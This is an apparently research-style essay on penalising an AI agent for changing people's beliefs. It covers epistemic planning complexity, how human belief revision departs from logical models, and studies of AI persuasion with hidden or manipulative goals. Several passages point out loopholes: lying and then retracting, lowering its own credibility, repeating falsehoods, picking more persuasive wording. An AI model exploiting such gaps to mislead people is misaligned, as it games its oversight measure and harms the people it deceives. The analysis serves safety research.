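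Plan existence can be undecidable even when the agent is limited to a short list of approved actions. Bolander and colleagues describe a proof of this by Lê Cong and others that uses two people, six facts, a fixed goal and three fixed actions, so only the initial belief state varies. Adding plausibility orders doesn't remove the undecidable cases, because a plausibility model behaves exactly like an S5 model when people find all the worlds and events they can't rule out equally plausible.

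In 2020, Bolander and colleagues classified planning tasks by the modal depth of their preconditions and postconditions. They left open the case where preconditions have depth one and actions change no facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, April 2026) proves that this case, too, is undecidable for two or more people. A precondition of depth one can be as simple as "Ana does not yet believe p", which an assistant might check before reminding her.

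Achilleos used another undecidable puzzle, Post's correspondence problem. Each tile has one string of 0s and 1s along the top and another along the bottom. The task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles from a given set, with repeats allowed, reads the same along both edges. In the planning task, the first actions add tiles to the sequence, which the model stores as two chains of worlds, one for each edge. Later actions remove matching symbols from the ends of the chains. The plan succeeds if these actions remove every symbol.

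### Restricting the actions or the length of the plan

Bolander and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of models that grow without limit and preconditions about what people believe. Planning becomes decidable if the designer removes either one.

In the example of the two generals and their messenger, models grow but the preconditions are about plain facts. The planner can't merge the worlds that successive messages add, and the messages could go on forever, so there are infinitely many belief states to search. But whether a message can be sent depends only on where the messenger is and whether the first general has decided to attack. Because of this regularity, a planner can decide, for any goal about what the generals know, whether it can be reached. For example, a goal of *n* levels of shared knowledge takes *n* messages.

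For tasks of this kind, a planner can build a finite automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal. An agent with the eight-formula list could build one automaton for each of the 256 combinations of truth values, discard the combinations whose automata accept no plan, and choose the remaining one with the lowest penalty. This works in principle, but the known time bound for a goal of depth *d* is a tower of *d* + 1 exponentials, or three for this list.

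If the actions also leave the facts unchanged, planning is easier because their order doesn't affect the result and repeating an action eventually stops having any effect. The agent only has to decide how many times to take each action. For a goal of depth *d*, an action with E events never needs more than Eᵈ repetitions. The secret message to Ana has two events, so its limit at depth two is four repetitions. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber lowered such limits by counting paths through the action model, which gives three in this case, and also showed that one message is enough. They used the older limit to show that the general problem is in EXPSPACE, and Charrier and others later reduced this to PSPACE.

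The other approach is to stop the model from growing. Bolander and colleagues call an action *separable* if no two of its events could occur at the same world. Public announcements are separable because they have only one event. The openly confidential conversation with Ana is also separable, because one of its two events requires p and the other requires ¬p. The secret message is not separable, because at a world where p is true, either the message or "nothing happens" could occur.

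| Restriction on the actions | An action it allows | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Separable, no change to facts | Telling Ana whether p is true while Ben watches | NP-complete |
| Separable | Switching on a light in front of everyone | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions about facts, no change to facts | Telling Ana p in secret | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions and postconditions about facts | Moving the keys while Ben is away | Decidable |
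| Preconditions of depth one, no change to facts | Secretly reminding Ana if she does not believe p | Undecidable |

If the initial model meets the S5 conditions, the openly confidential conversations in the first row, like public announcements, cannot give anyone a false belief. The restriction that makes planning easier therefore also rules out deception, provided the designer is right about who notices what. Bolander and colleagues also report a method by Kominis and Geffner that efficiently translates tasks with such actions into ordinary planning problems, so a designer could use existing software.

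Even these tasks can be difficult, because the agent has to choose which facts to reveal. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber proved that planning is NP-complete even if the agent can only announce plain facts in public.

A designer who doesn't want to restrict the actions can fix the maximum length of the plan instead. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, whatever the preconditions. There are only finitely many sequences to compare, so the agent can also handle penalties at every step and baselines that change as it acts. But with ten actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. In practice, an agent would probably generate a shortlist of promising plans by other means and choose the one with the lowest penalty, but it would not know whether it had missed a better one.

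### Limiting the depth of the beliefs

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes a planner that ignores beliefs nested more deeply than a bound *b*. After an update, the planner replaces the model with the smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to depth *b*. For example, if p is true at every world in a chain of *b* arrows, a single world with an arrow to itself can replace the whole chain. The planner starts with *b* equal to the depth of the goal formula and raises it whenever it fails to find a plan.

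Ignoring deeper beliefs is risky because they can affect shallower ones later, not only after announcements but after any action whose conditions concern beliefs. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a formula of depth *d* will be true after an action. The formula depends on worlds up to *d* arrows away from the actual one. Whether each of those worlds exists after the action depends on a precondition, and if the precondition has depth *m*, the agent has to look up to *m* arrows further. The model before the action must therefore be right to depth *d* + *m*. Postconditions count in the same way. Working back through *k* actions, the agent finds that its initial model must be right to depth

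*d* + *km*

For the eight-formula list, an initial model that is correct to depth two is enough if the actions' conditions are all about plain facts. If each of 20 actions instead depends on something like whether Ana already believes p, the initial model must be correct to depth 22.

The muddy children puzzle illustrates this depth budget. For each child, "she knows that she is muddy" has depth one. With three children there are two silent rounds, each equivalent to announcing that no child knows her own state, which also has depth one. The initial announcement is about plain facts, so it adds nothing to the budget. The budget is therefore 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, which is the depth at which the initial announcement changes what the children know. An agent that tracked only two levels would predict that the announcement had no effect.

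The depth-bounded planner avoids such mistakes by tracking the remaining depth. Once a model is only approximate, each further action reduces the remaining depth by the depth of its conditions, and the planner abandons the sequence when too little is left to check the goal. Any plan it returns is therefore correct. If a plan of at most *k* actions exists, the planner finds one by the time its bound reaches *d* + *km*.

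In the worst case, the time needed is a tower of *b* + 1 exponentials, because the number of distinguishable belief states grows rapidly with depth. With one fact and two people, Ana and Ben, whose beliefs meet the KD45 conditions, there are 18 combinations of the fact and depth-one beliefs. At depth two, Ana's beliefs depend on which combinations of the fact and Ben's attitude to it she considers possible. There are six such combinations, so there are 63 non-empty sets of them that she could consider possible. The same is true for Ben, giving 2 × 63 × 63 = 7,938 belief states. At depth three there are about 10⁷⁶.

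Bolander, Burigana and Montali describe the problem as *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that for a fixed bound and fixed numbers of people and facts, the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the task. They suggest that these limits may be realistic in many applications. Another reason to keep the bound low is that people do not reason very deeply about one another. Judging by the figures for a single fact, though, the problem may still be impractical to solve beyond depth two.

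In experiments on standard test problems, the planner was consistently faster than a search that shrank its models by ordinary bisimulation. Both examined about the same number of belief states in most cases, so the planner's speed advantage seems to come from its smaller models.

They also designed a problem in which an agent has to turn on several switches, each supervised by a different person. Only the agent and a switch's supervisor notice when that switch goes on, and everyone else believes that nothing has happened.

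| | Depth-bounded planner | Ordinary bisimulation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 switches | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 switches | 3 minutes | No result after 30 minutes |

These times would not carry over to a planner with a belief penalty. The goal is only about the switches, so the depth-bounded planner uses a bound of zero and reduces every model to a single world, which removes all information about what the supervisors believe. With eight switches, each of the eight supervisors ends up wrongly believing that the other seven switches are off, for a total of 56 false beliefs. A planner that penalised these beliefs would need a bound of at least one, and the experiment does not measure how much slower that would be.

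### Uncertainty about what others believe

All these results assume that the agent knows the initial belief state. Bolander and colleagues point out that a planning agent will probably be unsure of other people's exact beliefs most of the time, so it needs a set of candidate belief states instead of one. If each of ten people may or may not have heard some news, there are 1,024 candidates, before counting differences in what these people believe about one another. The agent must then predict the result of each plan for every candidate and either average the penalties or use the largest.

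The formal results also get worse under this uncertainty. Logicians represent it with *multi-pointed* models, which mark several worlds or events as candidates for the actual one. Aucher and Bolander note that their undecidability result carries over to such models. De Haan and van de Pol proved that scoring is PSPACE-hard with multi-pointed S5 models, even with one person and no changes to the facts.

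Uncertainty makes planning computationally harder, even for an agent that ignores other people's beliefs. Aucher and Bolander report that ordinary planning in a fully known world is PSPACE-complete. If actions have unpredictable results and the agent sees only part of the world, the problem is complete for double exponential time. With probabilities and no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable for a single agent. Minimising an expected penalty over an unlimited future would therefore be undecidable even if the penalty covered only physical objects such as vases.

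Other people also speak and act while the agent carries out its plan. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats this as a game in which the agent has to reach its goal whatever they do. If both sides can only make public announcements, they eventually run out of announcements that change anything, because each one that does deletes at least one world. Finding a strategy that always works is PSPACE-complete in this case, whereas planning with public announcements is only NP-complete when nobody else speaks.

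## How human belief departs from the logical models

The penalties calculated so far depend on predictions about what Ana and Ben will believe, and these predictions come from models of ideal reasoners. People differ from ideal reasoners in some ways that make the penalty too high and in others that let an agent change people's minds without losing any reward.

### Conclusions that people fail to draw

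In a model built from possible worlds, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, an idealisation called *logical omniscience*. Suppose Ana knows that Saturday is her birthday, that all her friends have taken the day off, and that they would do so only to give her a party. In the model, she already believes that there will be a party. An assistant that points out the connection spoils the surprise but receives a penalty of 0. The penalty stays at 0 even if the party is listed as a secret, because Ana learns nothing in the model. Giving someone a mathematical proof also receives a penalty of 0, since a theorem is true in every possible world.

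The same idealisation can make a penalty too high, because the agent loses reward for false conclusions that nobody reaches. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) describe students who accepted that p is true if and only if q is, and then learned that p was true. Only about 72% went on to believe q. In standard deduction tests, where people see both sentences together, the figure can be as high as 98%. People may treat information that arrives later more cautiously.

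One repair is to separate what people have in mind from what they could work out. *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) gives each person background knowledge, which meets the S5 conditions, and a separate set of explicit beliefs. Perceiving a fact adds an explicit belief, and forgetting removes one. A person can also join two explicit beliefs with "and", or infer ψ from φ if they explicitly believe φ and their background knowledge includes "if φ, then ψ".

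In one example, two robots look after a woman who switches on a red light when she needs help, and both know what the light means. When they see it, each believes that it is red but must make one inference before believing that she needs help. Each must then make further inferences to believe that the other has reached the same conclusion. If the designer's list contained these explicit beliefs, an agent that prompted an inference would no longer score 0.

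The added computation is modest. Deciding whether a formula about explicit beliefs and background knowledge can be true is NP-complete for one person and PSPACE-complete for several, as in ordinary epistemic logic. With the mental operations included, Balbiani and colleagues proved only that the problem is decidable. The penalised agent must also know which conclusions each person has already drawn, which is a harder requirement to meet. The logic assumes that everybody performs each mental operation publicly, so nobody can work something out alone. It also still represents a belief as a set of worlds, and all theorems correspond to the same set. Someone who explicitly believes that 2 + 2 = 4 therefore explicitly believes every theorem, so the impact penalty for a proof is still 0.

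Özgün and Berto (2020), in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, trace part of the problem to the AGM postulates of Closure and Extensionality. In their logic, a person believes a sentence only if it is true in all the worlds they find most plausible and they grasp its topic. Someone who learns that Sonja is in Amsterdam will believe that she is in the Netherlands. They won't automatically believe that she is either in the Netherlands or on the planet Kepler-442b, because they may never have heard of the planet. A designer using this logic could count it as impact when an agent introduces a new topic. But in this logic, people who grasp a topic still believe every consequence of their beliefs about it, so telling Ana what her friends' plans imply would still score 0.

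A model can assign impact to a proof only if it represents the work of reasoning. *A dynamic epistemic logic for resource-bounded agents* (Solaki, 2019) adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, and lets people learn, forget and apply rules of inference. Applying a rule uses up some of a person's cognitive capacity. This fits the evidence that some inferences are harder than others. For example, people find it easier to infer q from "if p, then q" and p than to infer ¬p from "if p, then q" and ¬q. Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets also developed a logic of fast and slow thinking, in which people quickly fit new information into their existing beliefs and then work out its consequences step by step, with effort.

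Impossible worlds need some restriction, or the model would allow any pattern of belief and make no predictions. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, describes the double challenge as representing people who are not omniscient but still moderately competent. A designer who did this with resource limits would have to estimate each person's capacity and how much of it each rule uses. Özgün and Berto point out that such limits vary with time, memory and attention, among other things.

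### Degrees of belief

In a Kripke model, Ana either believes p or does not. Suppose she counts as believing p when she thinks it more likely than not. An agent that raises her probability for p from 0.49 to 0.51 receives a penalty of 1, because B_Ana p becomes true. If it then raises the probability from 0.51 to 0.99, it receives a penalty of 0. The extra penalty for false beliefs works the same way, so when p is false, the agent is penalized for creating a weak suspicion but not for turning it into a firm conviction.

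If the designer measures the change in probability instead, the two steps score 0.02 and 0.48. But this measure understates changes near certainty. Moving Ana from 0.99 to 0.999999 adds less than 0.01 to the score, but it raises her odds from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1, so she would need far more evidence to change her mind. A measure based on log odds would reflect this difference, but it would make the penalty for complete certainty infinite.

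Probabilities also conflict with the standard logic of belief, in which someone who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". If Ana gives p and q each a probability of 0.7 and considers them independent, she gives "p and q" a probability of only 0.49. The designer would also need a probability for every world and, for nested beliefs, probabilities over what other people's probabilities might be.

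Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory is a compromise. It gives each world a whole number for how surprising it would be, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. The firmness of Ana's belief in p is the rank of the least surprising world where p is false. If the firmness rises from 1 to 5, she still believes p, but a penalty can count the difference of 4. Her belief in "p and q" is as firm as the weaker of her beliefs in p and in q, so the conflict does not arise. However, the designer has to decide what a difference of one rank means in practice.

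Yes-or-no belief is still useful in a model that includes degrees of belief. Elio and Pelletier observe that anyone who has to act must decide what to accept, and that new information can contradict what was accepted. A penalty could therefore count changes both in how firmly people believe something and in what they accept.

### Weighing the source

The AGM postulate of Success requires listeners to accept whatever they hear. Elio and Pelletier cite considerable evidence that people are more likely to reject, ignore or reinterpret information that conflicts with their beliefs. Their own experiments do not test this, because the instructions said that the new information was true.

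Suppose a trusted friend has told Ben that p is true, and an agent now tells him that p is false. A model that assumes Success predicts that he changes his mind, which scores 2 plus the surcharge *c*. If he ignores the agent, the real change is 0. The assumption does more harm when the agent is correcting a mistake, because the agent will wrongly conclude that the correction worked and that it need not try again.

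Plausibility action models can represent such a listener, but the designer has to estimate how far he trusts the agent, which may vary by subject. The agent can also change this trust. If every change of belief carries a penalty, an agent that nobody believes can say anything without losing reward, so an agent may benefit from making itself less credible. A list of Ben's current beliefs about the facts would not show this loss of trust. The designer would have to add conditional beliefs such as "Ben would believe q if the agent told him q".

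### What people give up when beliefs conflict

AGM leaves open which beliefs a person gives up, so designers usually assume that people change as little as possible. Elio and Pelletier tested this assumption in five experiments. In the first, 120 students at the University of Alberta read a rule, a specific fact and the conclusion that follows from them. For example, the rule might be that if an ancient ruin has a protective force field, aliens called Pylons live there. The students then learned that the conclusion was false and chose one of three ways to restore consistency. Half of them saw the problems as science fiction, and the other half saw them written with letters and nonsense words.

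| Choice | Believed p, learned ¬q | Believed ¬q, learned p |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule "if p, then q" and reject the specific fact | 20% | 25% |
| Reject the rule and become unsure of the fact | 34% | 46% |
| Reject the rule and keep the fact | 48% | 29% |

Dalal's operator, which moves to the nearest world that fits the new information, gives the bottom row in both cases. Students chose this row most often in one case but not in the other, where nearly half of them gave up more than they had to. Most people rejected the rule in both cases, but this may depend on the kind of rule. Elio later found that how firmly people hold on to a rule differs between causal claims, promises and definitions.

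In another experiment, 35 students accepted that if c is true then h is, that if h is true then m is, and that c is true. They then learned that h was false. This doesn't contradict m, and Dalal's operator keeps it. But 81% of the choices left m uncertain, and only 14% matched the operator's result exactly. The students seem to have noticed that they no longer had a reason to believe m.

The last two experiments compared four formal definitions of minimal change, including Dalal's. In one problem, students first accepted that p, q, r and s were either all true or all false. They then learned that p was true and that r and s were false. In the world nearest to their original beliefs, q is also false, because that world differs from "all false" only on p. When 120 students were given two options, 6% chose this world and the rest left q undecided. When 43 new students were given four options,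 7% chose it. Another 30% were unsure even about r and s, although they had just learned that both were false. Across all the problems in these two experiments, between 6% and 22% chose Dalal's revision, and almost nobody followed any of the four definitions consistently.

These students chose from lists of invented statements, which is very different from giving up a belief of one's own. Later experiments asked people to explain the conflict in their own words. In one, 31 Princeton students read that a certain diet makes people lose weight, that it also gives them a good supply of iron, and that John followed it. They then read that John had not lost weight, and were asked to explain why and then to say whether he had a good supply of iron. Minimal change implies "yes", because nothing they read cast doubt on the claim about iron. Across all problems of this kind, 31% of the answers were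 "yes", 37% "maybe" and 30% "no".

A penalty that counted beliefs and disbeliefs about John's weight and iron would predict two changes. If the students at first believed that he had enough iron, they made about three changes on average. The result does not depend on the students overlooking the conclusion about iron. In a further experiment, people wrote down what followed before they learned of the conflict, and afterwards they still accepted the other conclusion only 15% of the time.

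Which beliefs people keep seems to depend on how they explain the conflict. If a television is on but shows no picture, a fault could easily explain it, and the television is presumably still using electricity. If it is on but using no electricity, the conflict is hard to explain without doubting that it is on. People accepted the other conclusion 57% of the time in problems of the first type and 21% of the time in the second.

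*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) also concludes from the psychological literature that people try to understand an inconsistency before they revise their beliefs. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) formalizes this as an operator that takes an explanation of the surprising fact as input and uses it to revise a model of a person's beliefs. If the agent leaves people to find their own explanation, it has to guess which one will occur to them. It can predict their revised beliefs more reliably by supplying one, for instance by telling John's friends that he followed the diet but stopped exercising.

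### Beliefs that outlast a correction

A listener who meets the Darwiche–Pearl conditions drops a lie completely on accepting a truth that contradicts it, but people often keep relying on the lie, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained features of the fire. They did this less when the reports offered another cause.

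The effect matters most when the baseline is inaction from the start. An agent that lies to Ben and later retracts the lie returns to a distance of 0 in the model, so the penalty lowers its reward only until the retraction. The agent could lie to get something done and then correct the lie, although Ben would keep part of the false belief.

The logic of explicit beliefs can model this. When one of the robots forgets that the light was red, it loses only that belief and still believes that the woman needs help. A designer could treat a retraction the same way, removing the false claim but leaving the conclusions people had drawn from it. The agent would then need a record of those conclusions.

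This seems to contradict the experiment with the chain of beliefs, in which most people stopped believing m once h was false. But those students could see every sentence and an explicit link between h and m. Someone who reads a correction to last week's news has to remember which of their other beliefs depended on the original story. A model that kept every conclusion would therefore be as wrong as one that removed them all.

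### Wording, repetition and forgetting

Under the AGM postulate of Extensionality, only the content of a statement matters, not its wording. The students accepted "p if and only if q" in one problem, and a second problem used the equivalent "either p and q are both true, or both are false". In a science-fiction version of the second problem, 56% did not come to believe q after learning p, compared with about 28% for the "if and only if" wording. The story may account for part of the difference. If wording has such effects, an agent can choose the more persuasive of two equivalent sentences without changing its predicted penalty.

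Logicians call a theory *hyperintensional* if it distinguishes between sentences that are true in the same possible worlds. *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2019) presents a hyperintensional revision operator that allows "framing effects", where equivalent contents lead to different revisions. The logic of Özgün and Berto also allows them, but only when the sentences differ in topic. The two sentences about p and q have the same topic, so the logic treats them alike. It would also treat "the patient will survive" and "the patient will not die" alike if "die" means "not survive", since adding "not" does not change the topic.

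A designer could distinguish these sentences by recording the sentences themselves. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) gives each person a stock of explicit beliefs and derives the implicit ones from it. But a distance between two such stocks would also count differences in wording that affect nobody, so belief states with the same content would no longer always be at distance zero.

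Repetition has no effect in most of the models either. Once a public announcement has deleted the worlds where p is false, a second announcement of p deletes nothing and scores 0. Yet *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which repetition made people rate a claim as more accurate. An agent could therefore repeat a falsehood a hundred times and receive the same penalty as for saying it once. With ranked beliefs, the designer could let each repetition make the belief firmer, but would need data on how quickly the effect levels off.

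People in the standard models also never forget anything. If an agent told Ana p a year ago and she has since forgotten it, the model still represents her as believing p. The penalty for reminding her is then 0, although the reminder changes what she thinks. The logics of Balbiani and colleagues and of Solaki both include forgetting as an operation, but to use them, the agent would have to estimate when each person forgets each thing.

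### Limits on reasoning about other minds

If the three muddy children could follow only two levels of knowledge about one another, they would learn nothing from the initial announcement, and none would know at the end that she was muddy. The rollouts would still penalize the agent by about 2.9 for making the announcement, because they assume perfect reasoners.

People can also err in the other direction, by treating a few levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge. In a 2020 study of a two-player coordination game, Thomas Bolander, Robin Engelhardt and Thomas Nicolet found that players tried to coordinate when they had only shallow knowledge of what the other player knew, despite heavy penalties for failure. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben may each wrongly assume that an email has made its contents common knowledge. An ideal-reasoner model would not predict this false belief, so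 the agent that sent the email would not be penalised for it.

A designer can respond by limiting how deeply each person reasons in the model, as in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023). Unlike the other repairs, this one can reduce computation, because the agent can ignore distinctions that nobody draws. But the limit must be right for each person. If it is too low, the agent will miss effects on people who reason more deeply. The designer also cannot tell from the limit alone what people assume about the levels they do not consider.

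### When the listeners are machines

A defender of the logical models could reply that the modelled agents need not be people. Klassen and colleagues' definition of epistemic side effects also covers the beliefs of machines, and a machine might reason as the logic assumes.

The reply is sound for some programs. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) studied a simulated settlement whose inhabitants are deterministic programs, each with an explicit store of beliefs and a number for how far it trusts a source. The researchers gave the same false testimony to inhabitants that trusted its source and to others that distrusted it. The trusting ones made about 900 futile attempts to act in each run, and the distrusting ones made none.

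A designer can read both the beliefs and the trust settings of such programs. Yes-or-no belief also suits them, because they act on a belief regardless of how strongly they hold it. But the Success postulate holds only for those that trust the source. AGM would also be a poor guide to how they learn from failure, because their decisions ignore the environment's refusals.

Language models fit the logic less well. Hu and colleagues showed 14 of them selections of true social media posts about six news events and asked whether the posts supported particular rumours. No single post established any of the 1,090 rumours, but twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took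 a majority vote of five agents or had another model review the evidence.

In public announcement logic, true posts delete only the worlds where those posts are false. Worlds where the officer was not the first victim would remain, so an ideal listener with no other information would not believe the rumour. The predicted penalty for showing the posts would therefore be too low. A plausibility order can represent the mistake, but the designer would first have to find out which stories each model treats as plausible. Checking the evidence separately is a partial remedy. When the researchers added a monitor that looked for direct support in the posts, the accuracy of four models' decisions rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

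Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied how long persuasion lasts in three small language models. They recorded each model's position on controversial questions before a persuasion attempt, immediately after it, and again after eight unrelated exchanges. The table compares messages that appealed to authority with a baseline with no persuasive tactic.

| Model | Tactic | Changed and stayed changed | Changed, then reverted | No change |
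|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | None | 52% | 29% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Authority | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | None | 33% | 6% | 62% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | Authority | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| llama-3.1-8b | None | 87% | 1% | 13% |
| llama-3.1-8b | Authority | 75% | 1% | 24% |

Appealing to authority made lasting change more common in two of the models and less common in the third, so a designer who fitted an account of trust to one of them would mispredict another. Some positions also reverted without any counterargument, which neither AGM nor a public announcement allows.

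Persuasion also affected how agents did web research on unrelated topics. Afterwards, they took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16.3% more sites. Agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes. A penalty on what these agents say they believe about the disputed question would miss this effect, however accurately the designer measured their answers.

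## Estimating people's beliefs from data

A designer could measure people's beliefs instead of deriving them from a model of ideal reasoners. The designer could ask people what they believe before and after they talk to the agent, or compare their beliefs with those of a control group. Both methods give results only after the agent has acted, so an agent that has to choose its words before it speaks needs a prediction, which a language model might supply.

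### Asking people before and after

In the experiment behind *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people in the United States rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response to each one. The study defines *belief shift* as the number of points a rating moves towards the AI's position. A *belief switch* occurs when the rating crosses the midpoint.

The researchers varied how much detail the responses contained and how confident they sounded. Ratings moved by 10.6 points on average when the AI hedged, 15.6 when it used a neutral tone, and 13.2 when it added phrases such as "undoubtedly". Only the neutral tone produced more switches than hedging did. More detail increased both shifts and switches. A model based only on a claim's content would predict the same penalty for the neutral and emphatic versions.

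In 19.3% of trials, participants moved away from the AI's position. Some had misread the response, since participants misidentified the AI's position in about 10% of trials. The figure falls to 12.2% when movement is measured against the position they thought the AI had taken. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so participants who moved away from its position on those ended up with less accurate beliefs. A listener who meets the AGM postulates would never do this. However, no participants rated the claims twice without reading a response in between, so we can't tell from the study how much the ratings would have moved anyway.

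A penalty on the difference between the two ratings would use the starting state as its baseline, which creates an incentive to interfere. The questions can also influence the answers. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for a rating after every message from a language model. They warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Some questions would even cause the harm they are meant to detect. For example, asking the guest of honour whether she expects a surprise party would make her suspect one.

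The timing of the designer's questions also matters. Moore and colleagues found that about half of their participants barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs substantially early in the conversation and then partly drifted back. A single questionnaire midway through the conversation would overstate the final change for the second group.

### Comparing people with a control group

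*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest of these experiments, a set of nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to show how much they supported a policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

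About a third of the participants then talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told this model not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group read information cards instead. Everyone then gave a second rating and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

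The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale that the participant already favoured. They counted it as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards argued for. They compared the groups using *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. On public policy, 232 people flipped and 276 did not after talking to the model without manipulative instructions, which gives odds of 0.84. After reading the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83.

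| Outcome | Instructions to the model | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Agreed to a free action | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
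| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value at which the model and the cards have the same effect.

The researchers chose the cards to favour one side, so the cards are not a neutral baseline. The cards flipped 31% of the people who could flip on public policy, 35% in finance and 46% in health. A ratio of 1 therefore means the model influenced people as much as another slanted source did. If a designer used this baseline for a penalty, an agent could, without losing any reward, mislead people as much as a biased leaflet does.

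It also complicates the comparison between domains. The model had its smallest effects in health, where the cards had their largest. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more persuasive because they appeared to be reviews from a focus group, and that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health.

Moore and colleagues used a control closer to silence. Control participants rated one claim (for example, that social media are making people stupid) but talked to the model about something unrelated (for example, whether dogs are better than cats). People who discussed the claim itself moved significantly further in the model's direction.

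Results in the DeepMind study also varied by country. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while those two countries differed from each other less often. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened those views. These comparisons pooled the AI and card groups, so they do not show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed by country. But they do suggest that a model of belief or action fitted to one country may not work in another.

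A simpler penalty might count manipulative tactics in the agent's messages and ignore beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such tactics are connected to belief change by having a language model look for eight of them in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of responses from the model with only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their sources correlated with more. These correlations do not show that any tactic caused the difference. Still, an agent penalised only for its tactics could stop using most of them and still change people's beliefs about as often.

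### Predicting what a person will believe

A control group gives an average effect, but an agent that talks to Ana needs to know how its next message will affect her beliefs in particular. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether language models can predict this. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent hidden aim or no hidden aim, and it answered with or without using the person's profile. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated, before and after the conversation, the statement that investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

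Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and the root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. The best model, GPT-4o, had an error only about a tenth lower.

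Adding people's demographic details and personality scores hardly helped. The correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and stayed almost the same for the other three models. The models were also slightly biased, with GPT-4o underestimating the average change by 1.3 points and Llama-3.1-70B overestimating it by 2.8. Existing tests for manipulative language did much worse than any of the four models, since most of their scores had almost no correlation with the size of the change.

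These predictions came after the conversation ended. An agent that is still planning would also have to predict what the person will say, which adds error.

Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight language models to play the original poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters most, but its agreement was slight. Some of the errors may come from the data, because a poster can ignore a good reply. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so averaging their answers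 would probably not remove the error.

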